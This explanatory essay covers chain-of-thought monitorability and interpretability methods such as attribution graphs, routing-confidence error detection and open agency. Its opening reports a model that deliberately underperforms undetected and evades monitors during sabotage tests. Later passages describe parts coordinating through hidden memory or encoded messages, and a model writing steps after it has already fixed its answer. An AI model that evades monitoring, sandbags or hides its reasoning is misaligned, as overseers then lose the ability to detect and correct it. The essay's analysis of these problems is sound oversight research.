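OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less *monitorable* than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its chain of thought is less able to tell what the model is doing. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

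OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer document on the model's tests, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes its finding that monitorability was significantly lower across most output lengths. The decline is a setback for a method that OpenAI researchers had promoted. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several of them co-wrote a 2025 paper describing chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents.

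These results concern misconduct more than mistakes, because OpenAI obtained them largely by instructing the model to hide something. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. A model that misreads a delivery date has not been told to hide anything and has no obvious reason to conceal the error. The decline therefore matters most for investigations like the one into the Hugging Face attack, where the evidence about motive came from what the agents had written to themselves.

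OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out many steps, those steps will appear in its chain of thought. But a model can read a date from a document without writing anything, so the step where the importer's failure began may be missing from the chain of thought simply because the model didn't need to write it down. A separate extractor has to output the date, even when it is easy to read.

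Changes in architecture could reduce the written record further. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, describes recurrent depth, which OpenAI used for part of Astra. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once, produces a piece of text, and takes that text as input for the next step. With recurrent depth, the model passes the token through the same block of layers several times before it produces any text, and each pass can replace some of the work of a written step. Kahn reports studies in which such models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

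Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and colleagues replied that they had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Pachocki also said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several of the experts Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that even if OpenAI goes no further, other companies might. Unreadable reasoning takes less compute, which is also the incentive for agents to exchange vectors rather than words. A single model and a set of services could both lose their readable records in this way.

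### Tracing a result through the network

Even an ordinary language model does some of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, routinely takes several intermediate steps before it produces a word. They traced these steps in three stages.

They first broke the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, into parts that people can interpret. A single artificial neuron is usually a poor unit for this because it responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the first one's computation using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at any moment. They looked at passages of text that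 activate a feature to work out what it represents. Some features represent particular words, and others broader ideas, such as a sentiment or a plan.

The researchers then worked backwards from a word in the output to the features that had contributed to it, and from those to earlier features. This produced an *attribution graph*, in which the nodes are features and the links show how strongly one feature influences another. They removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed and tested the technique on a model with 18 layers.

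The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers finally test it on the original model. They suppress or activate a group of that model's features and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Their introductory example is the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, it named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

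Replacing Texas with California is a replay inside a single model, much like changing 8 June to 3 June in the extractor's message. It also suggests a way to locate faults. Suppose the model had answered "Sacramento" without any intervention. Active California features would mean it had put Dallas in the wrong state, while active Texas features would mean it had the right state but the wrong capital. The answer is the same either way, and the model writes no reasoning for such a short question, so an engineer could identify the step to repair only from the internal trace.

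*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's account of the research for general readers, describes a case in which tracing exposed a fault that the text would have hidden. Claude was asked to do a calculation, but it first settled on the final number and then worked out steps that led there. Someone reading the steps would assume they produced the number and would blame whichever line contained a mistake. The trace places the fault before the first line, when the model chose the number. A perfect score on ProcessBench would not help a reader here, because the failure began before the earliest wrong step in the text.

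### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in those the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The estimate relies on their own judgement of what counts as insight, without reference labels, so it can't be compared with the step-level accuracy of methods that read logs. Expecting the graphs to explain one in four of an importer's failures would be optimistic, because the importer can't choose which booking goes wrong and a supplier's document is much longer than a sentence about Dallas.

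The graphs have several gaps. Where the imitation differs from the original model, the researchers add error nodes, which measure the difference but have no interpretation. If a failure runs mostly through error nodes, the graph does not explain it.

The method also takes the model's *attention* patterns as given. Attention moves information from one place in a text to another. If the importer's model had booked the lorry for the invoice date, the graph might show that the date came from the invoice line, but not why the model used that line instead of the delivery line, which is what an engineer would need to fix.

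Testing the graph on the original model leaves some doubts. The researchers hold part of the computation fixed when they change a feature, so some of the effects they predict are guaranteed to appear. Some longer chains of influence in a graph may not exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output, which don't have these problems.

The list of known features is also far from complete. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts. Amodei set a goal that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and said he would bet strongly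 on a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years.

### Finding ordinary mistakes

To repair a fault, an engineer may need only a sign of where the reasoning went wrong. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, looked for such a sign in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router. For each token, the router gives every expert a probability and sends the token to the few with the highest.

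The researchers supposed that a router's behaviour might reveal when a model is on uncertain ground. For each step of a chain of thought, they calculated how much probability went to the chosen experts over the whole step (*M*), how much went to them near its beginning (*H*), and how much this varied within the step (*D*). They put the three measures on a common scale and defined the model's routing confidence as

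*C* = *M* + *H* − *D*.

They then kept everything before the step with the lowest confidence and had the model rewrite the rest, repeating this until the answer stopped changing or they reached a set number of rounds. In tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge, logic and following instructions, this raised the average accuracy of three models by 4.5 to 4.8 percentage points. On school arithmetic, DeepSeek-V2-Lite improved from 69.8 to 74.8 per cent.

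The models made these mistakes in the normal course of their work, so the result is more relevant to the importer than experiments with planted faults. But a higher score doesn't prove that the method found the faulty step, because a model that tries again will sometimes succeed even if the step it returned to was sound.

The comparison with LECO, an older method, partly answers this objection. LECO also rewrites the solution from a weak step, but it chooses the step by the model's confidence in the words it produced. The routing method beat it by 1.2 points on one model and 1.9 on another, so the choice of step seems to matter a little. To check the signal directly, Deng and colleagues compared it with the scores of other automated judges, which also make mistakes. A test on ProcessBench's human labels would have been more convincing. The three models are also small and about two years old.

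Even a perfect signal of this kind would show an engineer where the fault occurred but not why. It might lead the importer to the line where the model read the date, but not show whether the model had confused two digits or taken the date from the wrong line. The location may be enough when the model can retry the booking.

### Diagnosing a planted defect

Some faults don't belong to any one step. A model may have picked up a flaw in training that affects many of its answers, just as the copies attacking Hugging Face may have shared a defect. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault of this sort, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one team succeeded, and some of those teams used interpretability tools productively.

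The experiment shows that investigators can diagnose a hidden defect in a model that has no internal interfaces. It is weaker evidence that interpretability methods are useful, because Amodei doesn't report how many teams failed, or whether the successful ones could have found the defect just by questioning the model and studying its answers. The teams also knew there was a defect to find, whereas an importer with one late lorry first has to decide whether the model has a recurring fault or made a one-off error.

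Researchers could repeat this experiment with several services by planting a defect in one and giving investigators only the services' messages. They could then measure how much the messages narrow the search compared with a single model that has the same defect. A behavior that appears only when the services work together would be a harder test.

### Carlsmith's two routes

Carlsmith compares interpretability with the approach that Drexler called the open agency model. An open agency approach builds a transparent agent out of parts that remain opaque, while interpretability makes the parts themselves less opaque. (He also considers replacing machine learning with some new and more transparent method, but regards this as by far the most speculative option.)

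Carlsmith illustrates open agency with a corporation. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but an outsider can learn much about the company's plans from its memos if they reflect what drives its decisions. He counts the chain of thought as the most prominent current version of this approach. His classification groups a single model that reasons in text with a set of services that exchange messages, because in both cases people read what passes between opaque computations. Both arrangements share a weakness, since a chain of thought or a memo may not reflect what drives the decisions.

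Carlsmith mainly questions whether open agency is feasible and competitive. It may be impossible for a system to reach very high levels of ability while thinking in terms that people understand. The parts might also coordinate in ways that aren't visible in their messages, for example by hiding information in a shared memory or by predicting one another's behaviour. Even if legible systems are feasible, developers can probably reach the same ability faster and more cheaply by training the whole system together and letting the parts share an unreadable memory. His best guess is that open agency will eventually carry a significant extra cost, which grows as developers move more of the essential thinking into the readable parts. He thinks this cost may sometimes be worth paying, and that customers' demand for systems they can understand and steer might lead developers to adopt open agency.

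To make the messages more trustworthy, he also suggests using parts too weak to plot anything, or paraphrasing each message before passing it on, which would destroy a code hidden in the choice of words. The importer could also paraphrase messages to look for ordinary faults. If the scheduler books a different day when "arrives 3 June" becomes "delivery on 3 June", its booking depends on something other than the date.

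Interpretability researchers are still very far from understanding a network exhaustively enough to be confident that they have missed nothing important. A more fundamental problem is that some of what a network does may have no explanation short enough, or in concepts familiar enough, for a person to follow. Carlsmith is more hopeful about the practical problem of reaching an exhaustive understanding, because researchers can check interpretability results by experiment, which makes the work suitable for large numbers of AI systems to do.

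His purpose is to rule out dangerous motives before anyone gives a system real power, which sets a very high standard. An engineer investigating a late lorry already knows that something went wrong and needs only one correct explanation. A tracing method that explains a quarter of failures would be quite useful to that engineer, but almost useless as a guarantee of safety. Messages between services are also more useful for finding faults than for ruling out dangerous motives, because a service with no motive to deceive can still misread something, and an engineer can trace that mistake.

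### Inside the services

The importer's services are themselves models, and the message log records only what goes into and out of each one. It shows that the extractor received a document that gives 3 June and returned 8 June, but not whether the extractor misread a digit, took the date from another line, or relied on a general expectation about that supplier. Each fault needs a different repair. The log is enough if the importer can buy a better extractor, but the company that makes the extractor needs to look inside it.

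Tracing would also help on the receiving side. Suppose the extractor passes on "3 June, subject to confirmation" and the scheduler makes a non-refundable booking. The log would show that the scheduler received the warning. Attribution graphs might show whether the warning had no effect on the scheduler's choice or was considered but outweighed by something else. An engineer would rewrite the scheduler's instructions in the first case and its booking rules in the second.

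Interfaces could also make tracing easier. An attribution graph starts from a particular piece of output, which the investigator first has to identify in a long run by a single model. With separate services, the investigator can use the message log to find the "8" in the extractor's reply and start there. The extractor also has a shorter input and a narrower task than a model that handles the whole order, so there should be less to search, although nobody seems to have measured the difference.

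Tracing features requires access to a model's internal numbers, however, and an importer who rents three services from three companies will not have that access. The importer can ask the extractor's maker to trace the error, but would be relying on the company that has the most to lose from the answer.
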